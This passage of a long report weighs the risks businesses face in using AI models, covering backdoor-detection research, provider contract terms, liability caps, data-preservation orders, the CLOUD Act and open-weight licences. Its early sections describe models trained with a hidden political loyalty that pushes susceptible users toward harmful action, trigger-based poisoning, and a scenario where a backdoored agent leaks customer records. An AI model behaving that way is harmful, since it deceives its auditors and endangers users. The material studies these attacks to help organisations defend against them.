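The theorems imply that no auditor can honestly promise a test that catches every backdoor in every kind of network, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. This is a fair warning about guarantees, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a backdoor is.

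### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

Lamerton and Roger's main experiment is closer to what an organisation might face, because it used ordinary language models and training. They gave Qwen2.5 models of three sizes a secret loyalty to a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged extreme and harmful action. In other conversations it behaved as a normal assistant.

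The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to activate it, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the activating condition, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. The researchers then audited the models, assuming five different levels of prior knowledge. They used five fixed black-box techniques, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties or writing the beginning of its answer, and collected 30 answers per technique for each model and level.

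| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the beneficiary | 0–17%, depending on technique and model |
| 5 | The condition and the beneficiary | Not comparable, since the auditor is only confirming a known loyalty |

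Even the best result, 17%, was only five answers out of 30. The zeros at level 3 came even though those auditors knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. It is hard to imitate a user whose views would help a certain politician without knowing which politician.

An automated auditing agent called Petri did no better at the first three levels. At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits of the three models. But the smallest model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before the loyalty training. Even an auditor who suspects the right loyalty therefore needs a clean model for comparison.

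The study's samples were small, and it used no white-box methods, which might have done better. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test set, so some audits may have failed only because the model did not misbehave. A buyer would still have received a clean report from those audits.

Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random samples from each mixture for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. The figures were three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. These counts are far too small for a reliable detection rate, but an investigator needs only one convincing example to look more closely.

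### Language models that read weights

A newer idea is to have a language model read the weights directly. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could identify the game a small network played from its weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in London that repeated and extended this work.

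Astra received the weights of two small language models as plain text and was told that one was poisoned. Each model had 190 million parameters, and the poisoned one produced gibberish after a trigger. Astra could read and write files but not run code. In other tests, it had to pick out the harmful one of two adapters, small sets of additional weights that change how a model behaves.

| What Astra had to identify | Correct | Result |
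|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | Far better than guessing |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | Could easily be luck |
| Adapter that always lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | Probably better than guessing |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings | No better than guessing |

Someone tossing a coin would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. The perfect score in the first row is also less impressive than it looks. Astra noticed that a few rare tokens had changed during the poisoned model's training but not the clean model's, and took them for the trigger. These tokens probably came from the random gibberish the model had learned to produce. Astra did not find the trigger or correctly describe the harmful behaviour in any of the tests.

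The law firm's specialist would have a harder task, because nobody can say in advance that exactly one of two files is bad, and because the firm's model would have many times more weights. Astra was better at reading networks that language models had written. It turned one game-playing network back into a short program that chose the same move in all 49,189 positions tested. But that network was a program written as weights, with each part built for a purpose, and training doesn't produce such tidy parts.

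Goworek and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. Astra and another language model they tested wrote most of the code for the experiments, and nobody had independently reviewed it.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The largest public effort on this problem was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, started in 2020. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The programme covered image recognition, language, game-playing and cybersecurity models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) presents the programme's conclusions.

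Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but its performance falls considerably on large ones, where a backdoor's traces become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger, was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, but it takes much more computing. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger.

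High scores in the programme's own tests didn't always carry over to other backdoors. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean and backdoored models. When the evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the results varied greatly, and the worst were roughly as good as random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, most detectors' scores dropped only slightly. A backdoor that works only some of the time can still be useful to an attacker if many people use the model.

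The evaluators also showed that recognising a known backdoor is much easier than finding an unknown one. They trained simple probes on a model's activations, using examples with and without the trigger, which required knowing the trigger in advance. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

TrojAI also found what it calls natural Trojans, weaknesses that arise without an attacker. An image model trained on pictures in which cows nearly always stand on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognize cows. Someone who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted trigger. So if an audit finds a phrase that makes the law firm's model misbehave, the firm has enough reason to reject the model, but not to accuse the uploader of planting a trigger.

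### Removing a backdoor

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem. The methods they tried could reduce the threat, but a firm that used them to clean a suspicious model instead of rejecting it could not be sure that the whole backdoor was gone.

The other studies support this. Fine-tuning weakened Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors in only some set-ups. Eggen and colleagues tried several defences, including pruning weights and adding noise to them, and none removed the backdoor without making the model useless. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training, but left the question open for their white-box constructions.

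One proposed defence aims to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The user adds random noise to each input, which may disrupt the small, precise change an attacker makes to trigger the backdoor. This works only if the user knows roughly how large that change is. An attacker who knows about the noise can make a larger change, and enough noise to defeat it may also ruin the answers to ordinary inputs. The defence also has no obvious equivalent for text such as a contract, since randomly changing the words could change the meaning.

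### What a clean audit allows an organisation to say

If the specialist finds nothing, the law firm still can't truthfully tell a client that the model has no backdoor. It can say which specialist examined the file, identified by its hash, on what date and with what methods, and that the specialist found no sign of the kinds of backdoor those methods can detect. The statement should include the methods' measured detection and false-alarm rates, and the kinds of trigger the specialist didn't test. If the firm later fine-tunes or compresses the model, the audit no longer covers the copy in use.

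The firm can make a stronger claim about its own work than about the model in general. It needs to know whether the model summarises its clients' contracts properly, not how the model responds to all 3 × 10²³ phrases. If 400 companies appear in those contracts, the specialist can put each name into 20 standard contracts and check whether any clauses disappear from the 8,000 summaries. A clean result would be good evidence that none of those names alone makes the model omit clauses from such contracts. It would not be evidence against a backdoor that requires both a name and a particular date.

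With access to the training data, the specialist could look for the poisoned examples directly, without first guessing the trigger. This is most practical for the uploader's fine-tuning data, which may be only a few thousand contracts. Searching the original model's data would be harder. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the harmful documents were such a small share of the training text that a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none, so the specialist would have to screen the entire collection.

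Even then, the data might look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data could survive all 11 data-level defences they tested, and they recommend examining the finished model as well. The specialist also has to establish that the data are complete and that the uploader trained the model on them, since a dishonest uploader could hand over a clean set. A backdoor of the kind in the 2022 white-box theorem leaves no trace in the data, because it comes from the choice of random numbers.

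The law firm can avoid some of these problems by using the uploader's data without the uploader's weights. It would download the developer's original model, check the contracts for anything suspicious and do the fine-tuning itself, with random numbers it generated. The uploader could not then edit the weights or tamper with the training. The firm would still depend on the developer of the original model, and on its own ability to recognise a poisoned contract.

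## What contracts for hosted models promise and where they stop

A customer that can't see inside a hosted service has to rely partly on the contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise business customers that they won't train models on their data without permission. But if one of them broke that promise, the customer would have to discover the breach and prove it, and the contract usually limits compensation to a year's fees.

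### The standard terms

Most customers accept the provider's standard terms without negotiating, either by clicking a button or by using the service for the first time. First use is enough under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. Its extracts from the agreement match the May 2025 edition on indirect losses and on the customer's right to leave after a change. Google has separate terms for Google Cloud and for the Gemini API, its direct service for developers.

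| Subject | OpenAI (May 2025 edition unless marked 2026) | Anthropic (November 2026) | Google (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | No | Only with the customer's permission |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the contract's end, except for legal duties and abusive content | Promptly on request, except for legal duties and backups | Paid Gemini API: logs kept for a limited period |
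| Confidentiality | Access only for people who need it and have a duty of secrecy | The same, and expressly covers prompts and answers | Limits on how Google may use confidential information |
| Availability | No uptime figure in the main agreement | "As available" | Service levels form part of the contract |
| Notice of changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality; 14 days for prices | 30 days for terms and prices; none if the law changes | 12 months before ending a service |
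| Audit rights | A copy of the latest audit report once a year; limited inspections for personal data (2026) | None in the main terms; a separate data addendum applies | A separate data addendum applies |
| Warranty | The service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is" | Disclaimed as far as the law allows |
| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims over the service and its output (2026) | Intellectual property claims over paid use and output | Intellectual property claims |
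| Liability cap | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's payments (2026) | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | 12 months' fees for the service concerned, with a different limit for some liabilities |

The ban on training is the clearest promise in the table, but it doesn't stop a provider from using a customer's text in other ways. OpenAI may use the text to prevent abuse and enforce its policies, which gives it a contractual basis for keeping logs and letting staff read flagged conversations.

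The promise also depends on which product the customer uses. In the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google promises not to use paid customers' prompts to improve its products. Under the 2024 edition, human reviewers could read what people typed into the free service, and Google warned users not to submit anything confidential. A junior lawyer who tried the free version with a real contract would have given up the protection the firm was paying for elsewhere. However, Google applied the paid terms to free use in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

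Google promises the most on availability. Its cloud terms for British public bodies include service-level agreements, which set targets such as uptime (Google, 2026). ConductAtlas reports that Google also gives a year's notice before it discontinues a service. OpenAI's customers can leave if an update materially reduces what the service does, but they have only five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide.

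Anthropic may suspend access if the law prohibits the service, if there is a risk of attack, or if providing the service would become materially more expensive, and it accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. A business in the same position as Fable 5's users in June 2026 would therefore have no claim under these terms.

The warranties are of little use to a customer who gets a wrong answer. OpenAI promises that its service will match the documentation, which describes features but doesn't guarantee that every contract summary will be complete. Both OpenAI and Anthropic make the customer responsible for checking output. If the law firm relies on a summary that omits a cancellation clause, it will struggle to show that the provider broke any promise.

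An indemnity is worth more, because the provider defends the customer against a lawsuit and pays any resulting judgment. But it covers only claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property, such as a copyright or patent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) list six exclusions, including cases where the customer modified the output, combined it with another company's product or ignored OpenAI's filters. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta features. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from combining its service with other technology, and almost every business that builds software on an API does this. The exclusion applies only to the extent that the combination caused the claim, but there is a lot of room to dispute that extent.

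These terms are better than those of many smaller AI companies. The best-known figures come from the contract-data company TermScout, which Stanford's CodeX, a centre for legal technology, published in March 2025. In that data, 92% of AI vendors claimed broad rights to use customers' data, only 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, and 17% of contracts included a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation. People usually quote these percentages without saying how many contracts they cover, so they are a rough guide at best.

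A law firm might buy a contract-review tool from a small company instead of using OpenAI's API directly. The small company would then be OpenAI's customer, and the law firm would have only the small company's promises. A training ban in OpenAI's agreement wouldn't stop the small company from training its own model on the contracts the firm uploads.

### Negotiated terms

Large customers can often get better terms, and governments routinely do. The reseller Carahsoft has published versions of agreements with OpenAI and Google for American federal buyers. In Google's, the word "Reserved" replaces the whole third section, which is how lawyers usually mark a clause they have removed without renumbering the rest.

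A company that can't rewrite the agreement may still be able to negotiate a few points. For the law firm, the most useful would be zero data retention, a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, a longer notice period and a right to see its own account's logs. Apart from its own updates to the terms, Anthropic recognises only amendments that both sides have signed in writing, so a promise in a salesperson's email wouldn't count.

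The negotiated document also has to take priority over the provider's web pages. OpenAI's online service terms, last updated on 13 November 2026, override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict. In the May 2025 edition of its standard agreement, OpenAI did promise that updates would not materially reduce the output indemnity in force when the customer signed, unless the customer agreed in writing.

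Providers can change even the most important of their standard terms. Google's public log of edits to its cloud terms, for example, includes a change to the clause that limits liability. A customer should therefore save a dated copy of every document in its contract, because the provider's website may later show only the latest version.

### What a liability cap leaves uncovered

Suppose a company has paid $10,000 a month for a hosted model for at least a year. The provider leaks its documents and the company loses $5 million. With a cap of twelve months' fees, the most it can recover is:

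12 × $10,000 = $120,000

$120,000 / $5,000,000 = 2.4%

The company has to cover the other $4.88 million itself or claim it from an insurer. If the leak happens after three months, the company has paid $30,000 and can recover at most 0.6% of its loss.

The law firm could fare far worse, because the liability cap depends on the price of the service, not the value of the documents. If the firm sends 400 contracts of 10,000 tokens each, at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the job costs about $20 plus a little for the summaries. If it has bought nothing else from the provider that year, the cap is also about $20, even if the contracts concern a purchase worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

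The cap isn't the only limit. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude indirect damages, which include lost profits. Suppose that $50,000 of the $5 million went on investigators and on notifying clients, while the other $4.95 million was lost business that a tribunal would class as indirect. The most the company could recover under each set of terms would then be:

| Cause of the loss | OpenAI | Anthropic |
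|---|---|---|
| Ordinary breach of contract | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Breach of confidentiality | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Breach of confidentiality through gross negligence | $5 million | $50,000 |

The difference in the second row comes from an easily misread clause in OpenAI's agreement. A breach of confidentiality or a failure to maintain the agreed security measures lifts the ban on indirect damages but not the cap, so the lost business counts toward damages only until the total reaches $120,000.

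ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes three exceptions to the cap from OpenAI's current text: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, indemnities, and the customer's own payments. The third doesn't help the customer. The gross negligence exception can, but it requires something much worse than an ordinary mistake. Leaving a database of customers' prompts open to the internet for months after a warning might qualify, while an unnoticed programming error probably wouldn't. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although the law can override a contract's limits in some cases.

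The exception for indemnities can also increase what the provider owes, since the provider has to cover a qualifying copyright judgment in full. The exception wouldn't apply to the leaked contracts, because the law firm's client would be suing over the exposure of its secrets. Even if the client presented that as an intellectual property claim, Anthropic's indemnity excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs.

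This exception also works against customers, because they must indemnify the provider too. In the May 2025 edition, OpenAI's customers had to cover third-party claims "related to" their content, without a cap. If the firm's client sued OpenAI directly over a leaked contract, OpenAI could argue that the firm had to pay. A court might well refuse to apply the clause to a leak that OpenAI had caused. Anthropic's equivalent is safer for customers because it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement.

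An ordinary negotiated cap of five times the annual fees would raise the limit in the original example to $600,000, which is still only 12% of the loss. Providers would understandably resist much higher caps because a single fault could affect thousands of customers at once, and a company that charges $20 for a job can't insure a deal worth hundreds of millions at that price. Limits on liability are also common well beyond AI. ConductAtlas has found them at 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

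### Noticing a breach and proving it

The cap matters only if the customer knows that something went wrong. If an employee of the provider copied one of the firm's contracts, the firm's software would keep working as usual. If the provider trained a model on the contract, the firm would see nothing in its account.

In the data processing addendum to its agreement, OpenAI (2025) promises to report any breach of personal data without undue delay, but only after it becomes aware of the breach. The addendum covers only personal data. It would often apply to a customer's contract, which usually contains some names and signatures, but it might not apply to a spreadsheet of secret prices.

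The addendum also lets customers inspect OpenAI's compliance once a year at their own expense, but only as far as data protection law requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. The results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer that found a problem couldn't freely warn others. An inspection is a lot of work for a firm that spends $20 on a job, and it would probably reveal more about OpenAI's procedures than about what happened to one contract in June.

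The firm could collect some evidence itself by putting an invented company with an unusual name into a test contract, sending the contract to the provider and later asking new models about the company. If a model described the contract correctly, the firm would have good reason to suspect that somebody had trained on it, provided the text had never appeared anywhere else. A model's failure to recognise the name would prove very little, because models don't memorise most text that appears only once in their training data.

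In January 2025 a customer sued LinkedIn in California, claiming that the company had broken its contract by disclosing paying customers' private messages to train AI. He suspected this because of changes to LinkedIn's settings and privacy policy. He withdrew the case about ten days later, after LinkedIn gave his lawyers evidence that it hadn't used the messages that way. The claim may have been wrong, but he couldn't check it before suing, and the evidence that resolved it came from LinkedIn itself.

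A tribunal can order a provider to produce its logs, if they still exist. Zero data retention, the strongest protection for a firm's secrets, leaves the provider with less to produce. A firm that wants both confidentiality and evidence should keep its own record of what it sent, when and to which model, and what came back. That record would be fairly good proof that the model gave a wrong answer, but it wouldn't show what the provider's employees did with the text.

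Disputes with OpenAI and Anthropic go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Anthropic's European customers would arbitrate in Dublin and the rest in San Francisco. Arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit, but the proceedings are usually private, so other customers may not learn of a successful claim. The small number of public cases is therefore poor evidence of how often providers break their promises.

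### Secrets and people outside the contract

A provider can repay money it loses, but it can't undo the disclosure of a firm's confidential plans. If it reveals that the firm plans to buy a company, rivals can make a higher offer and employees can start looking for other jobs. OpenAI accepted in its May 2025 agreement that damages alone wouldn't be a sufficient remedy for such a disclosure, so the injured side may also ask for a court order. An order can stop an employee from sharing the document again, but it can't retrieve every copy that has already circulated.

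If a provider has trained a model on a customer's contract, it can delete the contract, but the weights will still contain some of what the model learned from it. To remove that reliably, the provider would have to retrain the model without the contract or stop using the model, and a customer with a $120,000 claim is unlikely to get it to do either.

The contract also binds only the parties to it, so it does not bind a criminal who breaks into the provider's servers. OpenAI accepts responsibility for its subcontractors, such as Cloudflare, but within the same liability limits. OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim responsibility for any outside database or application that the firm connects to the model.

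The contract also doesn't protect everyone whose secrets the firm sends. The client has an agreement with the law firm but not with the provider, and the businesses on the other side of the client's contracts may have no agreement with the firm or the provider. The client and these businesses might have claims under general law, but they usually can't enforce the provider's promises to the firm. If the firm promised its client strict confidentiality but accepted a $20 cap on the provider's liability, the firm has to cover anything it owes the client above that amount.

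### When a court orders a provider to keep data

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The Times and other publishers had argued that the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI objected that this overrode its privacy commitments to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June.

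The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without zero data retention. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention, for whom OpenAI had no such logs to preserve. If the law firm had sent a contract through the API in June 2025 with the default retention setting, the summary would have stayed on OpenAI's servers long after the usual 30 days. OpenAI wouldn't have broken its agreement with the firm, because its terms allow it to keep data when the law requires it.

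OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The company went back to its normal deletion schedule but still had to keep the logs already saved under the order. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample came from consumer accounts and excluded API and business customers.

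Nothing indicates that the preservation order exposed any API customer's documents to the publishers. It did show that a court order can override a promise to delete data, even when the customer has nothing to do with the lawsuit. Zero retention held up better because the service was designed not to keep logs, so there were none for a court to demand. A court could still order the company to start recording data.

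### The US CLOUD Act

Governments can also demand data directly. In the 2010s Microsoft refused to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. The act requires communications and computing providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

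Investigators still need a legal order, and to get the content of a customer's files they normally have to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. A provider can challenge the order, including in some cases where obeying it would break another country's law. Critics sometimes overstate the Act's reach by suggesting that it gives American agencies open access to every file on an American company's servers.

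A customer can't escape American orders simply by choosing a data centre in its own country. On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without the French authorities' agreement. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. His answer is good evidence of a legal risk, but it doesn't show that any data was disclosed.

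Suppose the law firm is in London and has chosen British storage for its contracts. OpenAI promises to tell customers about a binding demand from law enforcement if the law permits, but an American court can forbid it to do so. Zero retention would again reduce what the provider has to hand over. If the firm ran the model on its own server, the authorities would have to approach the firm. It would then know about the demand and could raise legal privilege, the rule that protects certain communications between lawyers and clients.

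Using a provider from another country wouldn't remove the problem. The provider would have to obey its own government, and if it did enough business in the United States, it might fall under American jurisdiction as well.

### What contracts still achieve

The firm is still better off with a contract, even if nobody ever sues, because the contract affects how the provider's staff behave, mostly in ways the firm will never see. A written ban on training gives the provider's engineers a rule to build their systems around, and its security staff can cite the confidentiality clause when a colleague asks for access to customers' data.

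A contract also makes a dispute easier to win once the firm has evidence. The firm can show that the provider promised to delete a file within 30 days and still had it on day 60, rather than having to argue about what the provider should have done. Audit reports and breach notices help in the same way.

If the firm's insurance covers the leak, the insurer may pay the client and then pursue the provider in the firm's place. A signed contract with a solvent company gives the insurer somebody to pursue, though usually only up to the contract's liability cap. An anonymous reseller may offer unlimited liability on its website, but that promise is worth nothing if nobody can find its owners or its money.

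The largest providers also have far more to lose than the $120,000 in the example. A proven case of secret training on business data could drive away banks, hospitals and law firms all at once. Commercial pressure has already worked on a smaller matter, when Anthropic relaxed its 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 after businesses objected. But customers knew about that rule because Anthropic had announced it, and concern for its reputation deters a provider much less from doing something it expects nobody to discover.

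Regulators can sometimes punish broken promises before any customer proves a financial loss. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. It also accused the company of misleading users about face recognition, which it had developed partly with their photos. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. It didn't have to pay a fine, but losing a model can cost a company more than a small fine would.

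In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant. American authorities alleged that the company had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely, used them to improve its software and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. The penalty went to the government, not the families.

Both cases concerned consumers, and Amazon's also relied on a children's privacy law. In January 2024 the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models that it could act against them too if they broke their privacy promises to customers, and that they might have to delete models trained on unlawfully obtained data. As of November 2026, there appears to be no public case in which a business recovered money from a major model provider for secretly training on that business's API data. This may be because providers keep their promise, because customers can't detect a breach, or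 because claims are settled in private.

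## Licences and support agreements for models run locally

A business that downloads a free open-weight model gets a licence, which permits it to do things the copyright owner could otherwise forbid. It almost never gets a promise that the file is safe, accurate or even what the publisher describes. It usually has to pay for such promises, which several companies now sell for models that run on the customer's own hardware.

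### What free licences grant and refuse

The MIT License is under 200 words long. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes "without warranty of any kind, express or implied". An express warranty is a stated promise, and an implied warranty is one the law adds automatically, such as a promise that goods are of reasonable quality. The licence excludes both, and the software's authors accept no liability for damages.

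Apache 2.0, the other common choice, is much longer but provides no more assurance of quality. It adds permission to use the contributors' patents. Its liability clause also makes an exception where the law requires liability, such as for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts". The MIT License has no such wording, though a court would apply the same law to it.

Some developers start from these terms and add conditions, while others write their own licence:

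| Licence | Main conditions | Promise of quality | Must the user indemnify the publisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the notice | None | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | None | Only for promises the user makes when passing the software on |
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Obey a use policy; very large companies need separate permission | None | Yes, for third parties' claims over its use |
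| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | Very large products must display the model's name | None | No |

Meta's threshold is 700 million monthly users, counted when it released the model, so it affects only a handful of companies. The use policy affects far more, because it withholds the rights to Llama 4 from companies whose main place of business is in the European Union, although they may use products that others have built with it. If the law firm were in Paris instead of London, it would not be allowed to run the model itself. The indemnity is also easy to miss in a free product. If the firm's client sued Meta over an omitted clause, Meta could ask the firm to cover the claim.

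Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 adds one sentence to the MIT text, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display "Kimi K2" prominently on its screen. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from December 2025, uses the same revenue figure but gives companies above it no rights. Moonshot also released Kimi K2.7-Code under a "modified MIT license" in June 2026, according to aicentral in *Investor and Informant*, but a buyer can learn little from that label without reading the modification.

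### Whether a download creates a contract

A contract normally requires both sides to agree. Under Llama 4's licence, anyone who clicks to accept it or uses the model agrees to its terms. However, an administrator who downloads an MIT-licensed file with a script may never see the licence terms.

American courts have reached different results on whether the terms of free software bind its users, depending on what the user knew. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that people who downloaded a free program had not agreed to terms that appeared only below the download button. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let a contract claim proceed against a company that had built a free program into its own product and publicly acknowledged the licence. A law firm that reads a model's licence before using the model therefore has a fair chance of being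 contractually bound by it.

Whether the licence is a contract matters less to a user who wants compensation than to a publisher that wants to enforce its conditions. A contract would include the disclaimer, and without one the user has no contractual promise to enforce. The publisher, without a contract, would have to rely on copyright, and the law hasn't settled whether copyright protects weights, because a training program calculates them rather than a person writing them.

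A disclaimer can't exclude every kind of liability. California's Civil Code invalidates contracts that exempt someone from liability for their own fraud or wilful injury. English courts won't let a party exclude liability for its own fraud, and under German law no one can be released in advance from liability for intentional harm. An "as is" clause therefore wouldn't protect a developer who deliberately planted a backdoor and published the model as clean. But the injured user would have to prove that the developer knew about the backdoor, and the model's strange behaviour alone isn't enough to show that.

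### Suing over an altered copy

Suppose an online retailer hires a contractor to build a customer-service agent. The contractor downloads a free copy of a well-known model that an anonymous user has fine-tuned for customer service. When an email contains a certain phrase, the model uses its database tool and sends customers' records to an outside address. The retailer spends $400,000 on investigators, notices and compensation, and wants to recover the money from someone else.

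The uploader is the obvious culprit but is hard to find. No disclaimer would protect someone who planted the backdoor on purpose. In the United States, the retailer can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the hub to hand over the account's records. English courts can order similar disclosure. However, the records may contain only a throwaway email address and the IP address of a service that hides its users' locations.

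Even if the retailer knows the uploader's name, it needs a court with jurisdiction over the uploader and a way to collect on the judgment. If the uploader's assets are abroad, the retailer has to ask the courts there to enforce the judgment, which in some countries is slow or practically impossible. Legal fees could easily exceed what the retailer would recover.

The original developer is easy to find and may be rich, but it didn't make the altered copy. If subtracting the developer's published weights from the uploader's shows that the backdoor is in the difference, the claim against the developer has almost no chance. The retailer might argue that the developer should have made the model harder to tamper with, but the disclaimer would weigh against that argument, as would the fact that anyone with the weights can retrain them.

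The retailer could also sue the hub, which is easy to locate and has money to pay damages. But the hub didn't write the file, its terms normally disclaim responsibility for what users upload, and American and European law both limit websites' liability for other people's material. The retailer would have a better case if someone had warned the hub about this particular file and the hub had left it online. A clean scan result beside the download button wouldn't help the retailer much, because it isn't a guarantee.

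That leaves the contractor, usually the best party to sue. It signed a contract, was paid, chose an anonymous copy over the developer's original and gave the model access to the whole customer database. The retailer can argue that a careful contractor would have done none of this. But the contract may exclude faults in third-party components and will probably cap liability. If the cap equals a fee of $60,000, the retailer can recover at most 15% of its loss, and only if the contractor is still in business.

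If the retailer's own staff had downloaded the model, it would not have even this claim. In either case, its customers will hold the retailer responsible. It can improve its position slightly by recording the repository's name, the exact revision, the date and the file's hash, since the uploader can delete the account at any time.

### Paying for support on your own hardware

Apache 2.0 expressly allows a company that redistributes software to charge for support, a warranty or an indemnity, provided it takes on those obligations only for itself. The same free model weights, if released under this licence, can therefore be supplied with or without a contract covering these terms.

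Anyone can download IBM's Granite models from a hub under Apache 2.0, but the download comes with no indemnity. In 2023 IBM extended its standard intellectual property protection to the models it develops for watsonx, its AI platform. It put no cap on the indemnity and said that customers wouldn't have to indemnify IBM in return. A business can get this protection for Granite models it runs on its own servers if it installs watsonx.ai there.

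By contrast, since 2025 Google has sold its closed Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, which puts the hardware in the customer's own building and can run without any connection to Google or the internet. Nvidia's protected processors keep the customer's prompts confidential and hide Google's weights from the customer. The law firm would gain the confidentiality of a local server but would know no more about the weights than a user of the hosted model.

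Mistral and Cohere fall between these two. Both have published weights that anyone may study but that businesses must pay to use commercially, such as those of Mistral Large 2 and Cohere's Command A. In 2025, Mistral also offered to install Mistral Medium 3 on customers' own machines, without publishing the model's weights.

| Supplier | Support and patches | Indemnity | Can the customer inspect the weights? |
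|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite on watsonx.ai) | For the platform, under the product agreement | Intellectual property claims, without a cap | Yes; they are public |
| Google (Gemini on Distributed Cloud) | Google supplies the software and new versions | Intellectual property claims, for the services Google lists | No |
| Mistral | Set in the customer's agreement | Set in the customer's agreement | Yes for published models; otherwise only if the agreement allows it |
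| Cohere | Set in the customer's agreement | Set in the customer's agreement | Yes for published models; otherwise only if the agreement allows it |

None of the indemnities whose scope the table gives would have covered the retailer's $400,000. Like those for hosted models, they cover only intellectual property claims, and the retailer's problem was stolen data. It would have needed a separate promise from the supplier, such as one to cover losses from malicious code or a backdoor in the delivered files. Suppliers have good reason to resist such a promise, since nobody can test a model for every backdoor. A supplier could more realistically make the narrower promise that the delivered file matches a stated hash, and that it built the file from named weights and checked it in a stated way.

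For a firm with only one administrator, support can be worth more than the indemnity. Red Hat, which IBM owns, sells a supported version of vLLM, the inference program that had the serious flaws in 2025. Such a contract makes the vendor responsible for preparing patches. But patching the software doesn't repair the weights, so the agreement should specify whether the customer also gets corrected weights, and for how many years. A firm that wants an outside specialist to examine the model should also get written permission to do so and to show the results to its insurer.

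### Whether the supplier can reach a running copy

A paid supplier may also keep some control over what it has delivered. The issue came before two American courts in 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March of that year, the Department designated the company a supply chain risk.

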